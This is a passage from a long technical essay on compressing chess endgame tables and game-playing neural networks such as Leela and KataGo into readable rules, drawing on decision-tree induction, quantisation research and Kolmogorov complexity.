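A simulation is one trial in the search, like a playout in KataGo. With 400 simulations, the strong network made no mistakes in three-piece endgames. The answer to Interstice's second question is therefore encouraging for small endgames, at least for programs, because a learned player can come very close to the tables' results without consulting them. The test is lenient, though, because it accepts any move that preserves a win, however slow. Haque and colleagues did not establish how often Leela would take so long to win that the game would be drawn under the fifty-move rule.

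The remaining mistakes were more frequent in rarer kinds of position. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4 per cent of the test positions were draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2 per cent of those but in only about 0.15 per cent of the won positions. It also made more mistakes in positions at uncommon distances from checkmate. This may be because it saw fewer such positions in training, but the researchers had not yet counted how often they occurred in its training games.

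Search corrected most of the network's mistakes, but it could also introduce new ones. In one position, White wins by moving a pawn to d4 but only draws by moving the king to b3. Without search, Leela chose the pawn move because the policy head gave it a slightly higher probability, 0.356 against 0.348. But the value head rated the position after the king move higher, 0.146 against 0.105, so Leela chose the king move with search budgets of up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations, the search was deep enough to confirm that the pawn move won, and from 2,700 onwards Leela chose it again.

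The table's values for the two moves don't depend on the amount of search. A program that plays just like Leela has to choose the pawn move with no search, the king move with 1,600 simulations and the pawn move again with 2,700. The rules of chess explain why the king move is a mistake, but an explanation of why Leela makes it only at certain simulation counts has to refer to the probabilities and evaluations that training produced.

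Someone could try to describe the strong network without search as "perfect play, with 47,586 exceptions" and list the exceptions alongside the table. Each entry would be easy to read but wouldn't explain the mistake. The list also wouldn't reproduce Leela's moves in the other positions, since many of them have several moves that preserve the result and the table doesn't show which one Leela prefers. And because Leela's network takes recent positions as input, a complete list might need several entries for one arrangement of pieces.

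## Can a complete endgame table be turned into rules a person can use?

Since the late 1970s, researchers have looked for short rules that a player could use in place of an endgame table, mostly by having a learning program generalise from examples of an endgame. Some of the resulting rules are right in every position and some are easy to read, but few are both. With most of them, a player can tell only whether a position is won, not which move to play.

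Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a standard for success. According to Gaines in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Michie used the term "concept expressions" for descriptions that are correct, that a computer can carry out efficiently, and that a person can absorb and use. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, set a similar standard in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983). He called a set of rules "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and check it by applying it mentally to any example.

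### How a correct tree can be unreadable

Much of this work used ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that builds decision trees from examples. Chess experts choose the attributes, which are facts about a position such as whether the rook attacks the king. ID3 receives a list of examples, each with its attribute values and correct result. It starts with a small sample, builds a tree that classifies the sample correctly, and tries the tree on the remaining examples. If the tree gets any wrong, ID3 adds some of the misclassified ones to the sample and builds a new tree.

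At each branch, ID3 picks the attribute that leaves the least uncertainty about the result. If a fraction *p* of the examples are lost and the rest are safe, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Quinlan gave ID3 seven increasingly difficult problems in the endgame of rook against knight. The third was to tell whether the side with the knight was lost or safe. The examples covered 647 of the 648 possible combinations of values for seven attributes. Only 34 were lost, so the initial uncertainty is about 0.30 bits. If ID3 first checks whether the black king, the rook and the knight are in a line, the average uncertainty falls to 0.24 bits. If it first checks the distance between the black king and the knight, the average falls only to 0.28 bits, so the line is the better first test.

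The finished tree classifies every example correctly and has 20 end points. It is longer than necessary because its branches can't rejoin. After the split on the distance between king and knight, each branch has to repeat the same checks on other distances.

Gaines, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, rewrote the tree in 1995 as a general rule with exceptions. The knight's side is safe unless all of these are true:

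- The black king, the rook and the knight are in a line.
- The rook attacks both the king and the knight.
- The knight is at distance 3 from the black king, or next to the white king.
- The rook is at distance 2 or 3 from the black king, or next to the white king.

A chess player can see the point of these conditions. The rook gives check and will take the knight next. The third condition means roughly that the black king can't defend the knight, and the fourth that it can't take the rook. The 20-ending tree contains the same information, but a reader would have trouble finding it.

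Larger trees were much harder to understand. Michie described a tree that ID3 produced from the complete set of positions in a chess endgame. The tree was correct and ran efficiently, but chess experts could make no sense of any part of it. Michie called the result "just a total blackout", and Quinlan agreed that such a tree did not deserve to be called knowledge.

### Nine small trees for a pawn against a rook

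Shapiro had experts divide the problem into named parts before any learning began. He tried this on the endgame where White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. It is White's turn, and the task is to say whether White can win. White can win 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. The five endgame books he consulted didn't discuss this endgame, and the chess masters he asked thought nobody could write a full set of rules for it.

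White will win by making a queen unless something delays the pawn, so the experts divided the problem by listing the possible delays. For example, White's king may be in check, or standing on the square the pawn needs. Each kind of delay became a subproblem with its own tree, and some subproblems had subproblems of their own.

An expert trained each tree by entering positions one at a time. For each position, the program calculated the subproblem's attributes, prompted the expert for the answer and updated the tree. The expert could then read the new tree and look for a position it would get wrong. If two positions had identical attributes but different answers, either the expert had made a mistake or the subproblem needed another attribute.

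Shapiro allowed each tree at most seven attributes, and the code for each attribute was supposed to fit on one screen. When the code for one attribute reached 55 lines, he made it a subproblem with five attributes of its own.

The result was nine trees with 108 nodes in all, counting both the questions and the answers. (Gaines gives the total as 122, but the sizes that Shapiro lists for the nine trees add up to 108.) Almost every tree is a simple chain, in which each question either settles the matter or leads to the next question. The top tree has five questions:

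| Question, in order | If yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Is there a simple delay to the pawn's promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Is there a delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

In a skewer, a piece attacks two enemy pieces in a line and captures the farther one when the nearer one moves away. Suppose the white king is on a5, a white pawn on a7, the black king on g5 and the black rook on h2. If the pawn advances to a8 and becomes a queen, the rook moves to a2 and gives check. The white king has to leave the column, and the rook then takes the queen.

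The trees reach this conclusion as follows. White can't capture the rook, so the top tree turns to simple delays, which have their own tree. Black isn't threatening checkmate, and the white king is neither on a8 nor in check. The next subproblem is a double attack. The white king is on the edge of the board, the black king isn't in the rook's way, and a queen on a8 wouldn't attack the black king. Neither king controls a2, and the rook would check from the far side of the white king, so this is a skewer. The rook can safely reach the a-file, so the double attack works and the position is not won.

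If the rook starts on h4 instead, it has to give check from a4, where the white king can capture it. The tree for double attacks detects this from the white king's control of a4.

After about four weeks' work and 101 examples, the trees were wrong in 1,918 positions, or 0.9 per cent. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, supplied more examples, and after another six weeks only 15 errors remained. Nobody had used a complete table of the endgame until then. When Shapiro got one, he compared it with the trees, found the 15 errors and corrected them in under two hours. The trees could print an explanation of each decision, which helped him trace the mistakes.

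### What the experts contributed

Shapiro also gave ID3 all 36 attributes at once, without dividing the problem. Only 3,196 combinations of attribute values occur in the endgame, each covering about 66 positions on average. ID3 built 50 different trees from these combinations, all correct in every position. They averaged 95.6 nodes, and the smallest had 82. The legible solution was slightly larger than these illegible trees. It also took more resources to run, which Shapiro measured as memory multiplied by time. Description length would therefore have been a poor guide to which solution a person could use.

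The undivided trees needed more examples. Shapiro could rebuild the nine structured trees from 61 examples, while one of the correct undivided trees took 175. When he gave ID3 the 61 examples without the experts' structure, it produced trees that were right in 72 per cent of positions on average, compared with 62 per cent for calling every position a win. He calculated from this that the structure supplied about 84 per cent of the information in the finished solution. He also admitted that ID3 might work less well with many attributes at once.

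Gaines concluded instead that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the attributes they had chosen, such as whether a king controls the square where the rook will give check. He gave his own learning program all 3,196 combinations and let it write rules with exceptions, as in the rook-against-knight example. Without the experts' structure, the program produced a single diagram about as simple as the one he got by compressing Shapiro's nine trees.

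The two results are compatible. The program relies on the structure to identify which attributes matter together when it has only 61 examples, but it can work this out from the data when it has every combination. In both cases, people had already supplied the chess concepts. The choice of learning program also mattered. Stephen Muggleton's Duce divided the same endgame into 13 subproblems but needed 553 rules, which Gaines puts at ten or more times the size of his own diagrams.

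Gaines's two diagrams largely agree on common situations but differ on rare exceptions, such as positions where the white king is in check. More than one set of reasons can therefore fit a complete table, much as Méloux and colleagues found that thousands of explanations could fit one network.

A correct answer can also come with the wrong reason. Shapiro's experts had included an attribute for whether White is in checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other attributes already gave the right result. In one position where White has been checkmated on a8, the trees classify the position as "not won" on the grounds that the king is delaying the pawn. Shapiro thought the program should let experts insist on certain tests, such as checkmate.

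### How readable are the nine trees?

Each question in the trees tests an attribute, which is computed by code in the programming language C. By the sizes Shapiro lists, the attributes range from one statement to 41 and total roughly 350. Many are easy to follow because he wrote them as operations on whole boards. To check whether the black king can capture a pawn, for example, the program marks the squares next to the black king, removes those next to the white king and tests whether the pawn is on one that remains. One attribute instead compares row and column numbers directly, and Shapiro printed its code to show how hard that style is to understand.

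In an earlier experiment, Shapiro had used the same method on the endgame of king and pawn against king, but with a complete table supplying the answers. He could change an attribute whenever it failed in some position, and he often did. The resulting trees were correct, but he found the attributes clumsy and obscure. In the pawn-against-rook endgame he had no table at first, so the attributes had to make sense to the expert checking them.

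Shapiro rated the readability of his trees himself and didn't test whether people could learn to use them. His other evidence is that he started with no knowledge of the pawn-against-rook endgame and ended up able to discuss it on equal terms with Kopec. That is encouraging, but he had spent weeks building the rules, so it doesn't show that someone could learn as much by reading them.

His own English version of the trees suggests that they were still hard to read. He considered this short manual fairly faithful and potentially useful for teaching, but it leaves out the stalemate question, which settles 48 positions, and it has a mistake in the rules for when Black can soon attack the promotion square. The original tree answers yes if any one of four conditions holds, but the manual joins them with "and". One condition puts the black king on the a-file and another puts it on the eighth row,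 so all four could hold only with the king on a8. The tree answers yes in 27,677 positions, but a person who followed the manual literally would almost never recognise this kind of delay.

These mistakes don't affect the program, and a careful editor could fix them. But they show that proving or testing the trees doesn't establish whether an English version is correct. Someone rewriting a go network would have to check the version that people read.

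### The time and memory that rules save

Shapiro compared his methods on the 83,622 positions of king and pawn against king with Black to move. The times are for a small computer of the early 1980s.

| Method | Average time per position | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the result in a table | 4.5 milliseconds | 13.1 KB |
| Structured trees | 19.1 milliseconds | 6.8 KB |
| Undivided tree (average of 128) | 23.9 milliseconds | 7.0 KB |
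| Undivided tree (fastest) | 13.9 milliseconds | 6.9 KB |

The trees took about half the memory of the table but were three to seven times slower. Searching ahead without stored results would have taken far too long. Shapiro estimated that a player has about seven moves to consider each turn, and the longest win takes 38 half-moves, so a simple search might have to visit 7³⁸ positions, or about 10³².

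Saving six kilobytes no longer matters, so the readable version is useful today for what a person can learn from it. A computer that only has to produce the answer should use the table.

### When the concepts are missing

Other researchers gave their programs fewer ready-made concepts. *Learning rules from chess databases*, from Imperial College London, describes two tasks that Muggleton and others set in the king and rook against king endgame. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program learns rules written in formal logic.

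In one task, the program had to recognise illegal positions with White to move. These include positions where the black king is in check, since Black can't end a turn in check. The program could use only the pieces' rows and columns, whether one number is less than another, and whether two numbers are adjacent. A suitable rule might be that a position is illegal if the rook and the black king are in the same column and the white king isn't between them. The program can build "between" from two uses of "less than".

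Learning programs that did well on practical tasks had failed on simple chess problems like this one, even though it sounds easy for a person. The other task, finding rules for the exact number of moves in which White can force checkmate, was harder still. Muggleton's colleagues published preliminary results for wins in up to five moves, while the longest wins in this endgame take sixteen.

Haworth (2019), in *Chess endgame news*, gives three possible reasons why automatic rule learning had produced only a few results on chess endgames: researchers may have chosen the wrong attributes, the programs may have combined suitable attributes badly, or suitable attributes may not exist. We can't tell which is true from failure alone, because nobody can list every concept a future chess player might invent.

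In 1998, Haworth and M. Velliste tried small neural networks instead. They described each position of king and pawn against king with 32 numbers, including distances between the pieces and whether the pawn could run to the far side without being caught, and trained a network to predict whether White could win. It was right on 95 per cent of the 81,664 positions with White to move. Another network, trained only on the 20,643 positions with the pawn on the a-file, got all but 51 of them right.

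The mistakes involved facts that the inputs didn't include, such as that a pawn can move two squares on its first move and that a king can't move into check. In several positions, these rules make a pawn safer on a2 than on a3. From a2 it guards b3, so the black king has to approach through b2, and the pawn then escapes by moving two squares to a4. The network was also very confident in some of its errors, giving one won position a score of 0.001 out of 1 for a win.

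The network was no more readable than the table it learned from. It had 1,233 weights, and a reader could understand the inputs with familiar chess meanings without understanding how the network combined them.

### Exact encodings that nobody can read

Haworth and Velliste suggested that a program could keep a list of the positions their network gets wrong and check the list before using the network. The combination would always be right, but it wouldn't necessarily be smaller than a table.

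Haworth and Velliste stored each weight in 64 bits, so the network took up 78,912 bits. A plain list of wins and draws for all 81,664 positions needs only one bit for each. An error rate of 5 per cent means about 4,100 exceptions, and recording which positions they are would take at least about 23,000 more bits. The network and its exceptions would come to about 102,000 bits, a quarter more than the list. Shorter weights might have changed this, but they didn't try any.

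There is also a general limit on compressing tables. Seventeen bits can describe the placement of two kings and a pawn, with six for each king and five for the pawn. A table can assign either result to each of the 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations, so there are 2^131,072 possible tables, and no notation can describe all of them in fewer than 131,072 bits each. Haworth and Velliste applied this limit to a theorem that a network with 17 inputs, 17 hidden units and only 324 weights can reproduce any such table. For some tables, the weights together would need at least 131,072 bits, so at least one weight would need 405 bits or more.

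Real endgame tables have patterns, so they can be much shorter than this. Logic minimisation is one way to find the patterns automatically. It treats a table as a function of binary digits and merges entries that differ only in digits that don't affect the result.

In the counters game, for example, the losing piles of four and eight are 0100 and 1000 in binary. When a program has merged all the entries it can, it is left with the rule that a player loses when the last two digits are both zero. A decision diagram can store the same rule as a chain of checks on single digits. It resembles a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin, so it needs to store identical parts only once.

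In this game, the shortened rule is also readable, because the last two binary digits are the remainder after division by four. In chess, however, the digits would encode each piece's row and column, and a minimised formula would combine individual digits of several coordinates. That formula could be correct in every position without containing anything a player would recognise as a skewer or a delay.

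In 2025, Markus Böck used decision diagrams to record whether each position in Connect Four is a win, a draw or a loss. In this game, two players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. The diagrams take up 89.6 GB and cover about 4.5 trillion positions, which is about 0.16 bits per position. They are very compact, but nobody could learn to play by reading them.

### From judging positions to choosing moves

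Most of these systems reproduce only part of what a player needs. Shapiro's nine trees determine whether a position is won, but not which move to play. A program could try each legal move and keep those that lead to a won position, but it would also need rules for the new positions, and Shapiro's trees no longer apply once the pawn becomes a queen. Even rules that covered every position would, like a table without distances, fail to show which winning moves make progress if they gave only the result.

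Rules that give the exact number of moves to checkmate would solve this problem. In the rook endgame, White could always move to a position closer to checkmate. The rules would then preserve the fastest play, except for the choice between equally fast moves. But they would have to be right at every distance, and the preliminary results only go up to five moves, while most distances in that endgame are longer.

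People have also extracted advice from tables without a learning program. Haworth praises three books in which John Nunn, a grandmaster, analysed more than twenty endgames using tables that Ken Thompson had calculated. Nunn could choose concepts as he went along and decide which positions were worth explaining. At the end of the series, he was confident that explanations of endgames would keep getting friendlier to human readers. A book like this helps a player think about an endgame, but applying it still takes judgement.

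In 2010, Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko combined the two approaches for the endgame of king, bishop and knight against king. White can nearly always force checkmate, but this can take up to 33 moves, and strong players sometimes fail. The researchers wanted instructions that a student could follow at the board.

They used argument-based machine learning, in which a program picks out examples that its current rules handle badly and an expert explains them. The expert doesn't have to think of everything in advance. Each explanation can add a concept, such as a barrier that the defending king can't cross, and the program then tests the concept on other positions.

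The result was an ordered list of ten goals and a default. The first goal is checkmate. Others include confining Black's king near a corner of the bishop's colour, where White can force mate, and driving it towards the edge. The student looks a few moves ahead for the highest goal White can achieve, and uses the default if none is within reach. Chess teachers who read the instructions agreed they were useful and suitable for teaching.

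The goals don't reproduce the table's policy. A student who follows them may take more moves than necessary, since several moves can achieve the same goal and the fastest win may not pass through any of the goals. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to win, as long as checkmate comes before the fifty-move limit. But someone who used the goals to predict a table-based program's moves would often be wrong.

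| Attempt | What it keeps | Does it choose moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro's nine trees | The exact result, won or not won | No |
| Haworth and Velliste's a-file network | The result in all but 51 positions | No |
| Rules for distance to checkmate | The fastest wins, if right at every distance | Yes, by comparing the next positions |
| Connect Four decision diagrams | The exact result | Yes, by comparing the next positions |
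| Bishop-and-knight goals | A way to win, but not the fastest | Yes, with a short search |

In Connect Four, comparing results is enough to play perfectly because every move adds a disc, so the game must end. The diagrams therefore define perfect play, but they don't distinguish between moves of equal value or show which win is quickest.

The goals are the easiest in the table for a person to use during a game, but they preserve the least of the original play. Shapiro found a milder trade-off with king and pawn against king. Removing two attributes for special cases would shorten one of the trees from 17 nodes to 13, and the tree would still be right in 99.998 per cent of the positions it covered. He suggested that in harder endgames it might be better to leave out a few exceptions to keep the rules short enough for people to use.

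He next wanted to try the endgame of rook and pawn against rook. A. J. Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, had assured him that even the greatest experts could neither put their knowledge of it into words nor reliably judge positions and choose moves. So an expert could not supply dependable answers for such an endgame the way Kopec had. A table can supply them, but someone would still have to find the concepts.

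## How far can learned parameters be compressed?

In Filan's thread, Interstice raised the problem of learned coefficients as well as endgame tables. If much of a go program's knowledge is a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, the coefficients are whatever numbers happen to predict the winner best, and they may not be compressible. Interstice thought this probably made it impossible to write an equally strong program from scratch.

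Such a program would score a position *s* as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{20{,}000} w_i f_i(s)$$

where *f_i(s)* is the value of feature *i* and *w_i* is its coefficient. For example, the features could be all the possible arrangements of a 3 by 3 patch of the board. Each of the nine points is black, white or empty, so there are 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements, and *f_i(s)* could count how often arrangement *i* occurs. One sentence defines all these features, so nearly all the program's length would be in the coefficients.

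Go is symmetric, so rotating or reflecting a patch away from the edges shouldn't change its value. That leaves 2,862 coefficients to choose, which the rules of Go don't determine.

### Three things one might compress

Kolmogorov complexity is a precise measure of description length. For a file *x*, it is written *K(x)* and is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. Changing the programming language alters *K(x)* by at most a constant that doesn't depend on *x* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

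The counting argument that limits the compression of endgame tables applies to all files. Fewer than one file in 2^*c* can be shortened by *c* bits, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by even ten. If the 20,000 coefficients had been chosen by coin tosses, interstice would almost certainly be right. But they came from training, so the counting argument doesn't settle the question. Calculating *K(x)* can't settle it either, because no program can calculate it for every file. Compressing a file proves that it is compressible, but failing to compress it proves little.

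The answer also depends on what the shorter program has to preserve:

- **The exact weights.** It must reproduce the file of weights bit for bit.
- **The function.** It must give the same outputs in every position, but it can use different numbers or a different method.
- **The function within a tolerance.** Its outputs may differ by a stated amount, or its moves may differ in a stated share of positions.

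Each requirement is looser than the one above it, so the shortest program that meets it can't be longer than the shortest program that meets the one above, apart from a small constant for the code that runs the network.

Reordering and rescaling parts of a network changes its weights but not the function it computes, and removing this redundancy saves very little space. The main filters of KataGo's largest 2019 network take up 755 million bits at 32 bits a weight. Ignoring the order of the 256 grids inside each block saves about 1,700 bits a block, and fixing their scales saves one weight per grid. Together, these save less than 0.03 per cent. A much shorter exact program would have to calculate the outputs in a different way. In the counters game, a network might use hundreds of weights to do what "divide by four and take the remainder" does in one line. Researchers have reduced a few small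 trained networks to formulas like this.

### Keeping every digit

Large language models usually store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. For example, 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so the exponent bits represent −3 and the fraction bits represent 0.25. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that the signs and fractions were close to random, so they could barely be compressed. The eight exponent bits carried only about 2.6 bits of information, because most weights were of similar size and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred.

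Zhang and colleagues reduced each weight to about 11 bits by giving common exponents shorter codes. This shrank the language model Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 GB, and it still gave exactly the same outputs. *ZipServ* (2026) reports similar figures for other models and puts the theoretical limit at a compression ratio of about 1.51.

That limit assumes the program encodes each weight separately. A rule connecting distant weights could allow more compression, but this method wouldn't find it. Still, the results are roughly what interstice implies for the exact numbers. At the same rate, 20,000 16-bit coefficients would shrink only from 320,000 bits to about 212,000.

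### Deleting and rounding weights

Parameters can be compressed much further if the network's outputs are allowed to change a little. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little, and quantisation rounds the rest to a small set of values. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) collects some early results. Methods of this kind shrank one network for recognising handwritten digits from 8.6 million bits, with 32-bit weights, to about 400,000, a factor of 21, with accuracy still at 98.4 per cent. A network trained on small photographs shrank from 428 million bits to 14 million.

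Rounding a language model's weights to eight bits often has little effect on its standard test scores, but there are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for exact compression, cite a small reasoning model whose average score fell from 48.8 to 44.3 per cent after its weights and some intermediate values were rounded to eight bits.

Compressing weights to two bits or fewer is substantially harder than compressing them to three or four, according to *BiSCo-LLM* (2026). *All for 1-Bit* (2026) explains that a single grid of two-valued weights can't easily represent the varied sizes of a language model's weights or the relationships between them. The remaining weights have much more chance to compensate if the model is trained with one-bit weights from the start, or retrained afterwards, than if a finished model is only rounded. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language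 Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the limit is 1.58 bits per weight (log₂ 3), the information in a choice between three values such as −1, 0 and 1.

These papers mostly judge a compressed model by its scores on tasks, so they don't show how closely a Go network with rounded parameters would match the original's moves.

### Twenty thousand rounded coefficients

Exact coefficients may not matter. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people predicting something like a student's grades from several relevant factors often lose little accuracy by giving every factor the same weight, as long as they know whether each one helps or hurts. With equal weights, interstice's program would need only a plus or minus sign for each feature.

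We can estimate how closely the rounded program would match the original by assuming that the coefficients follow a bell curve, the features vary independently and by similar amounts, and the program chooses between two moves. The sign-only score then has a correlation of about 0.80 with the original score. The table shows how often the original and rounded programs would choose the same move. For four and eight bits, the allowed values are evenly spaced from four standard deviations below zero to four above.

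| Bits per coefficient | Total size | Same choice between two moves | Same choice 100 times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 640,000 bits (80 KB) | Almost always | Almost always |
| 8 | 160,000 bits (20 KB) | 99.7% | 75% |
| 4 | 80,000 bits (10 KB) | 95% | Less than 1% |
| 1 | 20,000 bits (2.5 KB) | 79% | About one in ten billion |

Real go positions wouldn't fit these assumptions well, because a single stone changes only the patches around it and a program has to choose among hundreds of moves. But the table shows why Dawes's point is more useful for building a good predictor than for making a copy. A 0.80 correlation may be good enough for predicting a noisy result such as a student's grades, but a copy with that correlation would play a very different game of go.

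Another advantage of signs is that a person may be able to work them out. A go player knows that a group is usually safer when it has more empty points next to it, so a program could derive that sign from a general principle instead of storing it. The player could not derive the coefficient's exact value, say 0.317, from any such principle.

### Why some models tolerate more rounding

Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models whose weights are partly redundant, offers a way to predict how much rounding a network can take. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use it to connect compression with the range of weights that give almost the same results. Training tries to reduce a network's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are. If a compressed network's loss can rise by at most ε, the weights need roughly

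$$\text{total bits} \approx \lambda \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where λ is the learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter.

Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with models that have two weights. If both weights matter in the ordinary way, λ is 1. If one has no effect, λ is 1/2, and in a more complicated redundant case it is 1/4. With ε at 1/256, the formula gives 8, 4 and 2 bits respectively.

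If none of interstice's 20,000 features duplicates information in the others, λ is half the number of coefficients, or 10,000. Reducing the permitted loss to a quarter then takes 20,000 more bits, one for each coefficient. Deep networks usually have a smaller λ for their size, because many changes to their weights cancel out or have no effect. Interstice's example is therefore less compressible than a typical deep network with the same number of weights.

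Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights of versions saved at different stages of training and found how few values each weight could take before the loss rose by 0.5. The models became harder to compress as they learned, and over much of training the number of bits required rose linearly with the researchers' estimate of λ.

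An increase of 0.5 is large, however. In the usual units for language models, it means the probability given to the correct next word, or piece of a word, typically falls by a factor of about 1.65. Researchers also can't calculate λ exactly for large networks, and their estimates depend on the settings they use. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the link between λ and compression than for any particular minimum network size.

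### How much information a weight can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested how much small language models can memorise by training them on random sequences. A model could predict these better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers measured the memorised information as the number of bits saved by using the model's predictions to compress the sequences.

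The amount memorised rose with more data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no information about the data.

The measured storage capacity of a weight depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a method similar to that of Morris and colleagues but found only 0.78 bits per weight in a different family of transformers.

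If these figures applied to KataGo's main filters, the filters' capacity would be between 18 million and 85 million bits, compared with the 755 million that their weights take up. KataGo's network has a different design, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the network can't have memorised its training positions. If its games lasted about 200 moves, the 2019 run stored search results for around 200 million positions, so even 85 million bits would provide less than half a bit for each. The network must rely on regularities that apply to many positions, although the numbers that express those regularities may still be hard to compress.

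A network's capacity also doesn't measure how much it has learned. A network that could memorise 85 million random bits might use its weights to carry out a much simpler rule.

### A minimum length for faithful programs

The random-data experiments show that some models cannot be rewritten as short programs. One model that Morris and colleagues trained had 6.86 million weights and memorised about 25 million bits. A program that made the same predictions would let anyone compress the random data by about 25 million bits. If the program were much shorter than that, the program and compressed data together would be much shorter than the original data, which is almost never possible for random data. The program must therefore have at least about 25 million bits in any programming language.

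The same reasoning applies to any part of a policy that can't be compressed. Let *R* be information that someone can recover by running the original program on chosen positions. A faithful program B reveals the same information, so B plus a short recovery routine of *c* bits is a description of *R*. It follows that

$$\text{length of } B \ge K(R) - c$$

If a tester can see the scores and recover interstice's coefficients to eight bits each, and the coefficients are incompressible, then B needs at least about 160,000 bits. That is 20,000 characters, or about seven printed pages. At 85 million bits, the minimum would be about 3,500 pages.

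Looser standards lower the minimum program size. Moves contain less information than scores, and a tolerance lets the programmer leave out some of *R*. A program that only has to be equally strong doesn't have to reproduce *R* at all. Some strong chess programs fit in a few kilobytes, but they don't have to play like any particular network. Interstice's argument is therefore stronger against a program that plays "just like" KataGo than against one that plays equally well. No one has measured how much of a go network is incompressible, so we don't know the minimum for KataGo.

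### The training program as a short description

Interstice described the coefficients as the ones that best predict winning. Taken literally, that description could be turned into a short program that works out the result of every position, tries every possible set of coefficients to a given precision, and prints the best. The program would be impossibly slow, but *K(x)* does not depend on running time, so by that measure the coefficients would be highly compressible.

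A network trained by self-play also has a short description that someone can run, consisting of the rules of the game, the training code and the random seed. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for go, chess and shogi. The games' rules and the training method are simple to describe, and AlphaZero uses no human games, so standard information theory implies that training added almost no information. Yet the finished network is large and plays better than any human. Ngo drew on the same contrast in Filan's thread when he called the training program too simple to count as a mental model.

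If KataGo's training code takes up one megabyte, it is 8 million bits, or about 1 per cent of the size of the main filters at 32 bits a weight. Rerunning the code reproduces the network only if the graphics processors' arithmetic is repeatable. Otherwise, an exact description would also have to record the differences.

Blier and Ollivier showed how training can replace a list of weights even when the data come from outside. Suppose Alice and Bob both have 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, but only Alice knows which digit each one shows. The obvious way to send the answers takes 199,000 bits. Instead, Alice can send the answers in batches:

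1. She sends the first few answers without compressing them.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same network on the answers sent so far.
3. Alice uses the network's predictions to compress the next batch, so the better the predictions, the fewer bits she sends.
4. They retrain the network and repeat until Bob has all the answers.

This took only 4,100 bits. Bob could then train his own network to 99.5 per cent accuracy on new pictures, although Alice had sent no weights. In self-play, the program produces its own data, so Alice wouldn't need to send the answers either.

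Researchers use a similar calculation to estimate how much information a finished model contains. They plot the loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level (*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, 2026). If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits an example to 1 over 10,000 examples, the area is 10,000 bits. Bob still has to train the model to gain that information, and the result won't be any more readable.

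### Limiting the running time

For the question about compression to have a useful answer, it must include a time limit. We can define *K_t(A)* as the length of the shortest program that gives player A's move in any position within *t* steps. A longer time limit can only make the shortest program shorter or leave it unchanged. Here are three ways to reproduce KataGo's raw network:

| Program | Length | Work before the first move | Work for each move |
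|---|---|---|---|
| List of every move | At least 10¹⁷⁰ entries | None | One lookup |
| Trained network | 755 million bits for the main filters | None | About 8.5 billion multiplications |
| Training code and seed | Perhaps 8 million bits | 19 days on up to 28 graphics processors | About 8.5 billion multiplications |

The time limit has to include the work before the first move. Otherwise, the third program would seem much better than the second, even though it has to generate and store the same weights before it can play. ESRogs's imaginary bot, which trains for a million years before it plays, is a more extreme example. The short generator of chess endgame tables is similar, since it makes the program smaller but requires much more calculation.

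Even when a short, fast program exists, there may be no practical way to find it. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, which expand a short seed into a long sequence. Cryptographers believe that no reasonably fast test can distinguish some of these sequences from random ones. Someone who has only the sequence would find no pattern and might conclude that it can't be compressed, even though the seed and a few lines of code would reproduce it. A researcher who studied a file of weights without knowing how training produced it could make the same mistake.

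Finzi and colleagues use "epiplexity" to mean the useful information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, as distinct from information that looks random to that observer. For example, Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by applying the rules at every step. One with less power does better to learn that certain groups of cells move across the grid as objects. Describing the objects takes more words than stating the rules, but it can save an enormous amount of calculation. Go concepts such as a living group are similar. A program that includes them is longer than one with only the rules and an exhaustive search, but they let a person judge a position in a reasonable time.

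### Why a smaller file may not be easier to read

A person who does one step a second has a very strict time limit. On a full board, 289 of the 3 by 3 patches fit entirely within the edges. The person could add up their coefficients in about five minutes, not counting the time needed to find each one. They could follow the calculation without knowing why any coefficient has its value.

Compression often makes a network harder to understand. The shorter codes that Zhang and colleagues used have to be decoded before anyone can read the original weights. A one-bit network is much smaller than the original, but a reader can't learn anything about go from a page of plus and minus signs.

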